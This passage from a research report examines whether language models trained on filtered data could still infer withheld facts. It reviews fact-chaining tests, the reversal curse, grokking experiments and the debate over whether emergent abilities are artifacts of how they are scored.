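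There is an extra risk that hidden reasoning inflated Gemini 3 Pro's results, because Google does not let users switch it off. To limit this, the test started the model's reply for it and counted any response that came back with reasoning as wrong. Some hidden reasoning could have gone undetected, but the model's failure on four-step questions suggests otherwise, since written reasoning makes those easy.

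The number of steps alone does not explain the failures. In another experiment, the prompt contained lookup tables with every fact needed, so the model only had to follow entries from one table to the next. When the prompt repeated the problem and the tables, Opus 4.5 could do three steps perfectly and four steps more than 75% of the time. This suggests that the harder part is retrieving facts from the model's parameters in the middle of a chain.

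### A forecast that failed

In January 2023 the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that future language models would still struggle to combine facts without written steps. Gao turned this into two questions on Manifold, a prediction market, about whether models would be able to solve two problems by 2026. The easier one was to add uranium's atomic number to the mathematician Leonhard Euler's age at death (92 + 76 = 168). The harder one was to name the element whose atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. The answer is lead, because 76 + 6 = 82.

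By the deadline, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro solved the easier problem in all 128 attempts. On the harder one, Gemini 3 Pro was right 80% of the time with filler and 20% without it, while Opus 4.5 was wrong in all 128 attempts. Gemini usually reasoned before answering unless the prompt included worked examples, which the market's rules probably did not allow, but it also solved the harder problem with a simpler prompt. Gao's prediction therefore failed on both questions.

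Larger sets of similar problems show that the second result would have been hard to foresee. On sums of two facts, Opus 4.5 scored 85.7% and Gemini 3 Pro 89.0%. When the models had to turn the sum into the name of an element, they scored 7.3% and 36.0%. This adds a step, because a model can look up the two numbers in a sum at the same time but cannot look up the element until it has the total. A forecaster who tracked only the sums would have expected the two models to do about equally well at naming elements.

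### Inferences that do not improve steadily

Some kinds of implicit inference, such as inferring the reverse of a stated fact, show no gradual improvement to extrapolate from. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a sentence saying that Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014, but the model did not give his name when asked who was mayor that year. This failure is now usually called the reversal curse. Training on "A is B" did not raise the probability of "B is A", so a more sensitive score would not have revealed partial learning.

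Balesni and colleagues note that other researchers have seen the same failure in models pre-trained on ordinary text and on large artificial datasets, so fine-tuning is not the cause. Berglund and colleagues suggest training on text that varies the order. If order matters, a filtered model's ability to answer a question may depend on how the remaining documents phrase a fact, which cannot be inferred from the model's size.

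The reversal curse has exceptions. For example, GPT-3.5 could invert the hidden functions. *Connecting the Dots* suggests that the model had learned to invert simple functions during pre-training, so it did not have to learn the reverse direction separately for each one.

Analogy is a different kind of exception, because increasing a model's size can help up to a point and then hurt. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, trained very small networks from scratch on an artificial world of two groups of items. The relations within one group exactly matched those within the other, much as planets circle the sun and electrons circle a nucleus. The networks saw most of the matching pairs and had to infer the rest by comparing the relations. They also had to chain two relations within a group. An ability like this could matter for filtering if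 a model applied the structure of a permitted subject to a withheld one.

The networks first memorized their training data, then learned to chain relations, and later learned the analogy. Larger networks were consistently better at chaining, but not always at the analogy. Networks with a width of 64, meaning that they represented each token with 64 numbers, almost never learned the analogy. Those with widths of 128 and 256 did best, and those with a width of 512 learned it less readily. In some runs, a network learned the analogy and then lost it as training continued.

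Adding layers also seemed to hurt at first, but the deeper networks recovered once the researchers adjusted the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. The decline at a width of 512 might likewise come from unsuitable settings. Either way, results from the smaller networks would have misled a forecaster. The smallest network gave almost no sign that the analogy was learnable, and the improvement up to a width of 256 suggested that 512 would do better still.

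## Why might a model learn the facts long before it can combine them?

A neural network can fit its training examples perfectly but fail on unseen cases, then start to succeed on them after much more training on the same examples. Researchers call this grokking. If a model trained on filtered data behaved this way, it could know every fact behind a withheld conclusion and still score zero on questions about it, even as further training brought the model closer to inferring it. Most of the evidence comes from small networks and artificial tasks, and only part of it applies to language models.

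### The discovery

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in the blanks in arithmetic tables. Transformers are the type of network behind today's language models, and these had about 400,000 parameters. One table contained division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 96 as hours do on a clock. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol that gave no information about its digits or size. The network trained on half of the 9,312 equations and was tested on the rest.

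The network got nearly all the training equations right within 1,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of the parameters). It showed very little sign of solving unseen equations until step 100,000, and it came close to full accuracy on them only near step 1,000,000, when it had trained on each equation in the training set roughly 100,000 times. Loss on the unseen equations got worse from about step 100 to step 100,000, so a forecaster tracking it would have thought the network was moving away from a solution.

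Networks took longer to generalize when they were trained on less data. In a task about combining permutations, networks trained on 25–30% of the table needed 40–50% more steps to generalize for each 1% of data removed. With much more data, the delay mostly disappeared. On some tables, such as $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, the network failed to generalize even when trained on 95% of the entries, so a long period without improvement is not evidence that generalization will follow.

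### A circuit that grew while the score stayed flat

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a network was doing between memorizing its training examples and generalizing to new ones. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of all sums modulo 113. It memorized the training sums quickly, but its accuracy on the other sums stayed low until it had made around 10,000 passes through the training data.

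The finished network added numbers by rotating around a circle. It placed the number $a$ at the angle $2\pi k a/113$ and turned by a further $2\pi k b/113$ to add $b$. It did this at several speeds $k$, and scored each possible answer $c$ by a weighted version of

$$\sum_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right).$$

Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer. A single speed does not separate the candidates well. With $k=14$, for example, an answer that is off by one still scores 0.71. But this network used the speeds 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and with equal weights their terms add up to 5 for the right answer and about −2 for one that is off by one.

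Once the researchers knew which waves mattered, they could go back and measure them at every stage of training. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five waves are kept in the network's output, so it measures how well the rotation method already works by itself. Excluded loss is the loss on the training sums when only the five waves are removed, and it rises as the network relies less on memorized answers.

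The network memorized the training sums until epoch 1,400. From then until epoch 9,400, ordinary loss stayed flat on both the training sums and the unseen ones, but the restricted loss began to fall and the excluded loss rose. The rotation circuit, the part of the network that carries out this method, was growing throughout this period. Loss on the unseen sums dropped suddenly only after epoch 9,400, as training removed the memorized answers. Until then, those answers had presumably overwhelmed the circuit's output on the unseen sums.

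These measures depend on knowing the finished solution. Nanda and colleagues also admit they had no way to predict when the jump would come.

### Why the general solution wins

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain the delay as a competition between two circuits, one that memorizes the examples and one that generalizes. The competition depends on weight decay, a common training technique that penalizes large parameters. Training then minimizes

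$$L + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $L$ is the ordinary loss, $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared parameters and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. A network that already gets every training example right can still lower $L$ by becoming more confident, but more confidence requires larger parameters. Training therefore gradually shifts towards the circuit that produces the most confidence for a given size of parameters.

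A memorizing circuit has to store every example, so it needs larger parameters as the number of examples $D$ grows, while a circuit that implements the general rule needs parameters of the same size however many examples there are. With very few examples, memorizing needs smaller parameters than the rule does. Above a critical amount of data, $D_{\text{crit}}$, the rule needs smaller parameters, and the model eventually uses it instead of memorizing.

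This explains which circuit wins, but the long delay also requires the generalizing circuit to be slower to learn. One likely reason it is slower is that its parts are useless without each other. If a circuit's strength is a product $w = w_1 w_2$, training changes $w_1$ at a rate proportional to $w_2$, and vice versa. Both grow slowly while they are near zero, then speed each other up as they get larger. Varma and colleagues built this into a simple simulation, and grokking disappeared when they made the two circuits equally fast to learn. Chaining two facts has the same structure, because a network gains nothing from looking up the second fact until it can find the first.

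The theory also predicted, surprisingly, that a network that had already generalized would go back to memorizing if it then trained on fewer than $D_{\text{crit}}$ examples. It did, and its accuracy on unseen cases fell from 100% to near zero. As predicted, the fall came at about the same amount of data regardless of the strength of the weight decay.

Weight decay cannot be the whole explanation, since the million-step run by Power and colleagues did not use it. Varma and colleagues suspect that ordinary training also favors economical solutions, but more weakly. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, instead trace grokking to how training loss and test loss depend on the overall size of the parameters. They produced grokking in tasks with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in arithmetic, so the delay depends partly on the training setup. Generalization is also not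 guaranteed. *Too Big to Think* reports that one transformer, trained for 1.5 million iterations, reached about 98% on familiar kinds of sums but stayed at 0% on the held-out kind.

### From arithmetic to facts

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) studied grokking in a task much closer to implicit inference. They invented 2,000 entities and gave each one 20 random facts. The training data contained all 40,000 of these basic facts, along with many conclusions that followed from combining two of them. For example, "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" would give "Barack's wife was born in 1964".

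The researchers chose 5% of the basic facts to appear in training only by themselves, never as part of a conclusion. I will call these isolated facts and the other 95% ordinary facts. One test used conclusions that followed from ordinary facts but were missing from the training data. A harder test used conclusions that followed from isolated facts.

In the main experiment, an eight-layer transformer fitted over 99% of its training data by step 14,000, after about 23 passes through it. Until then, its accuracy on the ordinary test questions had never exceeded 9.2%. It approached full accuracy on them only after about 50 times as many steps, or more than 1,000 passes. After 2 million steps, it had still not learned to combine isolated facts.

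The length of the delay depended on $\phi$, the number of two-step conclusions in the training data divided by the number of ordinary facts, which was 7.2 in the main experiment. With $\phi = 18$, the network reached 96.7% on the ordinary test before it had finished fitting its training data, so there was no grokking. But when the researchers kept $\phi$ fixed and added more entities, the gap between fitting the data and generalizing hardly changed. They concluded that the mix of data matters more than the amount.

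Counting what each circuit has to store shows why. Suppose there are $A$ basic facts, and ignore the few isolated ones. A memorizing circuit stores all the facts and all the conclusions, while a circuit that chains facts stores each one at most twice, for reasons that its layers make clear below. So

$$N_{\text{mem}} = (1+\phi)A, \qquad N_{\text{gen}} \leq 2A, \qquad \frac{N_{\text{mem}}}{N_{\text{gen}}} \geq \frac{1+\phi}{2}.$$

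The number of facts cancels out of the ratio. Memorizing requires at least 4.1 times as much storage when $\phi = 7.2$, and 9.5 times as much when $\phi = 18$. This does not really contradict the idea of a critical amount of data. In modular addition the rule has no facts to store, so each extra example increases the storage that memorizing needs relative to the rule.

These ratios are very high. In this artificial world, each ordinary fact leads to an entity with about 19 ordinary facts of its own, so each fact has about 19 possible conclusions. The training data contained about 38% of all possible conclusions at $\phi = 7.2$ and about 95% at $\phi = 18$. The network had seen hundreds of thousands of examples of the pattern, and inferring the missing conclusions was much easier than making a kind of inference whose examples are rare in the data.

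### One question, layer by layer

To see how the network produced its answers, the researchers converted its internal vectors into token probabilities at each layer, much as Yang and colleagues did with LLaMA-2. They also replaced a vector with one from a slightly different question and recorded how often the answer changed.

Suppose the prompt is "Barack", "wife", "born". In the lower layers, the network looks up Barack's wife. By layer 5, its vector at the word "wife" represents Michelle, and its vector at the word "born" still represents the relation to look up next. Layers 5 to 8 combine them and retrieve Michelle's year of birth, so the final vector gives 1964.

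The network already represented Michelle at layer 5 when grokking began, but replacing that vector had very little effect on the answer. The network was most likely retrieving 1964 from the phrase as a whole. The effect grew steadily during grokking, as the upper layers learned to do the second lookup. So the network had learned both facts and could do the first step long before it could use the result.

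This also explains the failure on isolated facts. The network does the second lookup in its upper layers, so those layers need their own copy of Michelle's year of birth. Training creates that copy only if the data includes a conclusion that uses the fact as its second step. An isolated fact is stored only in the lower layers, which have already run by the time the network identifies Michelle. When Wang and colleagues made the upper four layers share their parameters with the lower four, the network learned to combine isolated facts, though much more slowly than ordinary ones.

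The same mechanism might explain why the models that Balesni and colleagues tested could sometimes chain an invented fact with a real one, but not two invented ones. In the example about the Scala programming language, the real fact was the second step, and ordinary text could have taught the model to use it there. If so, a fact may be less useful to a model when the documents left after filtering only state it than when they also use it in arguments.

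### Comparing facts, and recovering missing ones

The researchers also tested comparison. They gave 1,000 entities values for 20 attributes, such as age, and trained a network on those values and on statements about which of two entities was older. The network again generalized only through grokking, but this time it also succeeded on isolated facts. Neither lookup in a comparison has to wait for the other, so the network retrieved both ages at the same time in its lower layers and compared them in its upper layers. It therefore needed only one copy of each fact.

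A variant of this task is the closest thing in these experiments to data filtering. The researchers deleted a tenth of the attribute values, about 2,000, from the training data. They kept comparisons between entities with missing values and entities with known ones, about 54 for each missing value. A person who knows that someone is older than a 30-year-old and younger than a 32-year-old can work out that they are 31, and the network did something similar. As it grokked, it learned to give the right value for most of the deleted facts when asked directly. It also correctly answered 99.3% of questions that compared two entities whose values were both missing.

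This is inductive implicit inference in a model trained from scratch, and it appeared gradually, long after the model had fitted its training data. But the clues were unusually helpful, since they made up almost a fifth of the data, contained no errors, and all had the same form.

### The jump without the circuit, and the circuit without the jump

*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that grokking is not the moment when a network learns to reason, though these results might suggest it is. The experiments used the same kind of two-step facts, in transformers that share parameters between layers and so can learn to combine isolated facts.

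A network trained on the usual data fit its training examples by about step 100,000. Over the next 200,000 steps, its middle layers began to represent the right linking entity (Michelle, in the example above) for questions about isolated facts. Its answers to those questions stabilized only after step 1,000,000.

The researchers then added training examples that used each isolated fact both as a first step and as a second step. By step 300,000, the network used the linking entity for every correct answer, so it had formed the circuit without the long delay. When they instead added examples that used the isolated facts only as second steps, accuracy on the test questions still rose late, as in grokking. But the linking entity did not appear in the middle layers, so the network was reaching its answers some other way.

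The difference mattered when the researchers fine-tuned the networks on 2,000 new facts. The network with the circuit could use a new fact as the first step almost immediately, but it still failed when the new fact was the second step. The network without the circuit learned the new facts but could not combine them. A late jump in a test score therefore does not show how widely the new ability applies. He and colleagues tried only a few data mixes, and they warn that their findings may not extend to ordinary transformers, which do not share parameters between layers.

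### Training time, data and model size

A graph of grokking shows one network's performance as it trains for longer on fixed data. This report forecasts the abilities of larger models, which are usually trained on more data as well. Training compute rises with both model size and training time, so it is easy to mistake a jump in performance caused by one for a jump caused by the other.

The experiments show that the mix of data can lengthen the delay or remove it. They support a jump in the ability to combine facts with training time, but not with model size. When Wang and colleagues repeated the two-step task with larger networks, the networks generalized in fewer training steps but otherwise behaved the same, and they still failed on isolated facts.

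Faster learning could nevertheless look like a sudden effect of size. Suppose a small model needs 700,000 steps to generalize and a larger one needs 300,000. A laboratory that stopped both at step 400,000 would see only the larger one succeed. Testing several saved versions of each model, instead of only the last, might show that the small model was still improving when training stopped. If so, its final score is weak evidence of what a model of that size can learn.

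### When a model sees most text only once

Language models usually see each document about once in pre-training, so they have much less opportunity to memorize first and generalize later. Nanda and colleagues tested the extreme case by training a small network on five-digit sums that it almost never saw twice. The gap between training and test performance vanished because nearly every sum was new. But the network still learned abruptly, with a separate sharp drop in loss for each digit of the answer. One of these drops didn't show up in the average loss because it overlapped with another.

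Pre-training is somewhat less extreme, because the same fact can recur in many documents. It also involves a huge number of skills. Varma and colleagues argue that the sharp transition in arithmetic depends on a large gap between an inefficient solution that is learned quickly and an efficient one that is learned slowly, with no solutions in between. They expect language models to have many circuits that vary widely in efficiency and in how quickly they are learned, which would tend to smooth out the overall curve.

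Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for the effect in ten saved versions of OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. They report that the model memorized different groups of training text at different times, and that performance on related test questions rose later, with a longer delay for harder material. This result is hard to interpret because they fine-tuned each version before testing it. They also grouped the test questions by when the model began to answer them correctly and kept doing so, which partly guarantees a jump in each group at that point.

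Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, criticize that study for using fine-tuning and lacking a separate set of unseen examples. They trained models with 35 to 130 million parameters on web text and tested whether the models preferred a grammatical sentence to a slightly altered, ungrammatical one. The models learned to choose correctly sooner when a pair's key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text. For five types of grammar, accuracy on the other pairs typically reached 80% 100 to 900 steps later, in runs of 2,000 steps. A sixth type showed no delay, and the researchers left it out of their main analysis.

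This lag is modest compared with the thousandfold delay in modular division. Phrases that occur in web text probably also contain more common words, which could explain some of the lag. The overall training loss fell smoothly and was no help in forecasting when each type of grammar would improve. The difference in log-probability between the two sentences generally rose over the same period as accuracy, so it gave little advance warning.

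Models can also lose rules they have learned. In *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), this happens within a single pre-training run even though the mix of text stays the same, and whether the model keeps a rule depends on how often the text supports it. A later version of a filtered model could therefore do worse than an earlier one on some inferences.

### Signs of progress before the score moves

The main lesson of grokking for a forecaster is that a model can make progress while its score stays flat. There is some evidence of this in language models too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI systems, cites one case in which attention patterns that track syntax formed before a model improved on a grammar test. In another, circuits for recalling facts formed while performance was flat. But according to the review, nobody has shown that the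 numerical findings about grokking carry over to large-scale pre-training.

Some internal measures change at the wrong time to be useful for forecasting. Liu (2025), in *Layer Specialization Underlying Compositional Reasoning in Transformers*, measured how much the layers of small networks took on different roles as the networks learned an artificial grammar. This specialization rose fastest in the first 5,000 steps, while the networks were memorizing. When they later began to handle unfamiliar combinations, it fell slightly in one type of network and barely changed in the other. Li and colleagues report that two measures of how OLMoE routes text through its parts correlate above 0.9 with test accuracy, far better than loss does. However, they calculated these correlations only for versions of the model saved after accuracy had begun its sustained rise, so the result doesn't show that the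 measures can give early warning.

To forecast what a larger model will be able to do, a laboratory would need to know what to look for before that model exists. Nanda and colleagues suggest studying a circuit in small models and then looking for parts of it in large ones. Their results give this approach some support, since the networks that learned modular addition with weight decay all used some version of the rotation method. But the networks settled on different sets of speeds, so the exact measure that tracked one network's progress would have missed much of another's.

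## Are sudden jumps produced by the way an ability is scored?

Grokking is a jump in one network's score as it trains. A forecaster must also account for jumps between model sizes. Since 2022, researchers have argued about how many of these reflect a real change in the models and how many come from the scoring. The more of them come from the scoring, the more early warning a finer score could give.

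### The original claim

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines emergent abilities as those that appear only in larger models. It collects dozens of examples in which performance stays near chance over a wide range of training compute and then rises well above chance. On one arithmetic test, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero, as did versions of Google's LaMDA with fewer than 68 billion. On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, models trained with about $10^{22}$ operations did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as much compute did substantially better.

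When scores stay flat as models grow, even a model's developers can misjudge the cause. The largest GPT-3 failed a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, which had a similar design and 540 billion parameters, later scored above chance. A developer could just as easily credit a data filter for a failure that occurs because the model is too small.

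Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. That follows only if nothing else about the smaller models is improving. On six of the tasks they also measured the loss on the right answers, and it improved in models whose scores were still flat. But they did not think scoring explained everything, because jumps also occur on multiple-choice tests, which don't require the model to get a long answer exactly right. They also could not tell from the loss at what size the score would start to rise.

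### How a smooth improvement can look like a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that the researcher's choice of score creates many of the jumps. Their derivation starts from a scaling law. Suppose that a model with $N$ parameters has a loss per token of

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{c}{N}\right)^{\alpha},$$

with $c$ and $\alpha$ positive. The probability of getting one token right is then $p = e^{-L(N)}$. If an answer has $k$ tokens and the test gives credit only when all of them are right, accuracy is about

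$$a = p^k = e^{-kL(N)}.$$

This treats the tokens as independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is false. The table shows the effect if the loss halves with every tenfold increase in size.

| Relative model size | Loss per token | Accuracy, $k=1$ | $k=5$ | $k=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 20% | 0.03% | 0.00001% |
| 10 | 0.8 | 45% | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 67% | 14% | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 82% | 37% | 14% |
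| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 100,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 78% | 61% |

The one-token column rises steadily from the start, while the ten-token column stays near zero for three rows and then climbs. Doubling the length of the answer delays every score by exactly one row. The size of the test also matters, because a model with a true accuracy of 0.03% gets about one question right in 3,000 and would almost certainly score zero on a test with 100 questions.

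Multiple-choice tests need a different explanation, since the model only chooses one letter. An answer is usually scored as correct if the right option gets the highest probability. If that option's probability rises from 24% to 26% and passes that of every other option, the score on that question goes from 0 to 1. However, the average over many questions jumps only if many of them switch from wrong to right at about the same model size, and the scoring formula doesn't explain why they would.

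### Testing the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-3 on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped at the largest sizes. When they rescored the same outputs by counting how many tokens it would take to add, delete or replace to correct each answer, the scores improved smoothly with model size. They also generated more test problems, which showed that even the smallest model was above chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, as $p^k$ predicts, where $p$ is the chance of getting each token right and $k$ is the number of tokens.

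"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examines BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. In a list of jumps that Wei had compiled by hand, two scores accounted for more than 92% of the cases: exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. This is limited evidence that scoring produces the jumps, because these are also among the most common ways to grade a test. Stronger evidence is that jumps in LaMDA's multiple-choice accuracy disappeared under the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the model's probability for each option and the correct value (1 for the right option, 0 for the others), added up over the options. The paper also warns that some apparent jumps could be due to chance, because BIG-Bench offers tens of thousands of combinations of task, score and model family.

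Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately created jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of jumps. In one set of networks trained to compress and reconstruct photographs, the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But the number of photographs with an error below a fixed cut-off rose sharply at a certain network size. This shows that scoring can produce a jump by itself, but it doesn't prove that scoring produced the jumps in language models. Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly leave open the possibility that some abilities really do emerge.

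*Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (Yue, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extends the derivation to models that always output their most probable token. Their scores depend on how often the right token ranks first, a share written here as $r$. In 24 models from four families, $-\ln r$ fell as a power of model size, and raising $r$ to the power $k$ gives the same kind of curve as in the table.

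The formula explains how a fast, smooth rise in $p$ becomes a jump in accuracy, but not why $p$ rose so fast in Schaeffer and colleagues' tests. The power law that Yue and colleagues found for ordinary text has an exponent below 0.1, so halving $-\ln r$ takes at least $2^{10}$, or about 1,000, times as many parameters, whereas the table assumed ten times. At that rate, raising accuracy on five-token answers from 1.8% to 61% would take about a billion times as many parameters, but the GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested differ in size by a factor of only 500. The probability of a correct digit must therefore have risen much faster than the average for all tokens in ordinary text.

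### When rival answers matter

Some jumps remain when an ability is scored differently. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and ran twelve tests on versions saved during training. When they plotted scores against pre-training loss, the three sizes fell on the same curve. Scores on eight of the tests improved from the beginning. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and two sets of mathematical word problems), every model stayed at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2.

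They rescored the two exams in two ways. The probability of the right option stayed flat until the same threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but Du and colleagues show that this can happen without any learning about the questions. A model that always answers A with full confidence scores 0 on the quarter of questions where A is right and 2 on the rest, for an average of 1.5. A model that gives every option 25% scores

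$$(1-0.25)^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2 = 0.75.$$

The score has halved, although neither model's answers depend on the question. Only a score below 0.75 shows that a model's answers carry any information about the correct ones, and the models did not score below 0.75 until they reached the threshold.

Du and colleagues reinterpret the LaMDA result in the same way. They suspect that Schaeffer and colleagues divided the Brier scores in their graph by the number of options. If so, only the largest LaMDA model beat uniform guessing on the four tasks shown, and the smooth curve mostly reflected models becoming less confident in their wrong answers.

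They also object to using only the probability of the right answer, because training can make wrong answers more probable too. Suppose a filtered model learns more biological vocabulary, and the probability it gives the right name rises from 1% to 4%, while the probability it gives a wrong name rises from 2% to 8%. The logit of the right answer rises from −4.6 to −3.2, which looks like progress, but the wrong name is still twice as probable. An early-warning score therefore has to compare the right answer with plausible wrong ones.

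Some of the researchers who wrote the 2023 reply later reached a similar conclusion. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) tracked individual questions across five model families. For about 90% of questions on a science test called ARC Challenge, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute. That share fell to 40% when they divided the probability of the right answer by the total probability of all the listed options. Switching to the Brier score did not restore the lost correlation.

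The paper's example is a four-option question on which the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4. The model answers correctly if the other 0.6 is spread evenly over the wrong options, but incorrectly if it is all on one of them. Such shifts among the wrong options do not cancel out over many questions, so the paper suggests forecasting the probability of each wrong option as well.

Du and colleagues' threshold is therefore good evidence that a continuous score can stay flat, at least on those exams. Scores on a reading test with a similar format improved from the start, so the flat scores were probably not caused by the models having yet to learn how to answer multiple-choice questions. Another laboratory cannot use the figure of 2.2, because it depends on the training text and on how the model splits words into tokens.

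A flat average can also hide opposite trends on easy and hard questions. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) groups the questions in six tests by how well smaller models did on them. Under a continuous score, performance on the easiest questions rose, fell and then rose steadily as models grew, while performance on the hardest fell and then rose. These trends can offset each other, keeping the average flat until both turn upwards. A forecaster who separated the questions by difficulty would have seen both trends.

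### Identical models that succeed or fail

Most graphs of emergent abilities show one model of each size, because training many would cost too much. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 small transformers of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the training examples. At many sizes, the models split into a group that had learned to add the longer numbers and a group that had largely failed.

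As the models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, while the average across random seeds rose more smoothly. The share of models that scored above 20% also mostly rose gradually. An average can therefore look smooth even when each model either has the ability or lacks it. A graph with one model per size can look smooth or sudden depending on the seed.

Zhao and colleagues still found the two groups when they replaced exact match with a continuous score, the highest loss on any single token of the answer. This is direct evidence that exact-match scoring does not create the whole effect. They also found that no model with fewer than three layers could add the longer numbers, but some models succeeded with three, well below the size at which most did.

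It's less clear how far this applies to language models. Zhao and colleagues took the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, randomly reset part of its last layer and trained it further on a mix of news and MMLU questions. With 10% MMLU questions, the 80 copies split into a group scoring near 0% and a group scoring 25% or above. The first group mostly failed to give a valid letter, so the split largely reflected whether a copy had learned the answer format. All 80 copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter version scored around chance or better. The copies' overall training loss formed a single smooth cluster, so it gave no sign of the split in MMLU scores.

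If implicit inference varies like this, a small model's failure is weak evidence that the next one will fail. Suppose 5% of training runs at a given size would acquire a withheld ability. Three runs would all fail to acquire it 86% of the time, and a laboratory would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Zhao and colleagues recommend forecasting the probability that a run succeeds separately from how well the successful runs perform.

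Loss itself can also change abruptly within a single training run. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, grouped examples whose loss changed in similar ways and found sudden improvements hidden by the smooth overall curve. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the review from November 2026, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all. But as with grokking, much of the remaining evidence concerns training time, not model size.

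### What finer scores show about implicit inference

The coin task in *Connecting the Dots* is the clearest case of an inference that was missed by accuracy but detectable with a finer score. Every model favored the answer "80%" over "70%", but how strongly it did so correctly sorted 22 of the 24 GPT-3.5 models by the coins they had trained on. Guessing would do that well about twice in 100,000 attempts. If the researchers chose the cut-off for sorting the models after seeing the results, such a result would be more likely by chance, but chance would still be a poor explanation.

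A simple model shows how both results can be true. Let $q$ be the probability that a model gives to the answer "80%", and suppose that

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = b + s \quad\text{or}\quad \ln\frac{q}{1-q} = b - s,$$

depending on whether it trained on the 80% coins or the 70% coins. Here $b$ is a general preference for the answer "80%" and $s$ is what the model learned from the flips. Whenever $b$ is larger than $s$, both kinds of model answer "80%". Comparing them removes $b$ and leaves a difference of $2s$.

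The comparison is essential because the probability from one model could not have separated $b$ from $s$. A laboratory could similarly train two small models, one with the suspected hints in its data and one without them. If the model trained with the hints gives the hidden fact a higher probability, relative to the same wrong answers, than the other model does, it has probably learned something from the hints, even if both models fail the test.

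Finer scoring does not always reveal hidden progress. It revealed none when Balesni and colleagues taught models two invented facts, or in tests of the reversal curse. Strict scoring alone does not explain the flat results in these cases or on Du and colleagues' exams.

Chaining facts also makes jumps sharper, because an error at any step spoils the answer. If each step succeeds with probability $q$, a chain of $m$ steps succeeds with probability $q^m$. The January 2026 test of chained facts provides a rough check of this formula. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-step questions correctly, which implies $q \approx 0.77$ and predicts 46% on three steps and 36% on four. It scored 34% on three steps and near chance on four. Claude Opus 4 scored 31% on two steps and 7% on three, where the formula predicts 17%.

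The longer questions may have involved harder facts, but a fixed number of layers would also cause this pattern, since each lookup leaves fewer layers for the next. Wei and colleagues make the related point that a task with $m$ sequential steps may need a network whose depth grows at least in proportion to $m$. A network that runs out of layers cannot finish the chain, however it is scored. A forecast based on single facts, or even pairs, could therefore overestimate performance on long chains at one model size, then miss a rapid improvement when a deeper model can complete them.

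### Which score matters for harm

Schaeffer and colleagues recommend continuous scores for forecasting, or very large tests if a strict score is necessary. But a strict score may be the right measure of danger. If a harmful procedure has ten steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the procedure 11% of the time, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time completes it 60% of the time. The continuous score is easier to extrapolate, but the laboratory still has to convert it into the probability that the whole procedure works.

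For a failure level $a^*$ and $k$ necessary steps, the formula gives the required success rate per step as $p^* = (a^*)^{1/k}$. A 50% chance of completing ten steps requires 93% per step. The conversion also magnifies errors in the forecast. A forecast of 90% per step, plus or minus three points, implies a 25% to 48% chance of completing all ten.

Dependence between steps can matter even more. If a model gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it has a 35% chance of completing all ten. If it tends to get either everything right or everything wrong, the chance could be as high as 90%. The per-step score is the same in both cases, so a laboratory also has to test complete procedures, perhaps on a harmless subject that small models can already handle.

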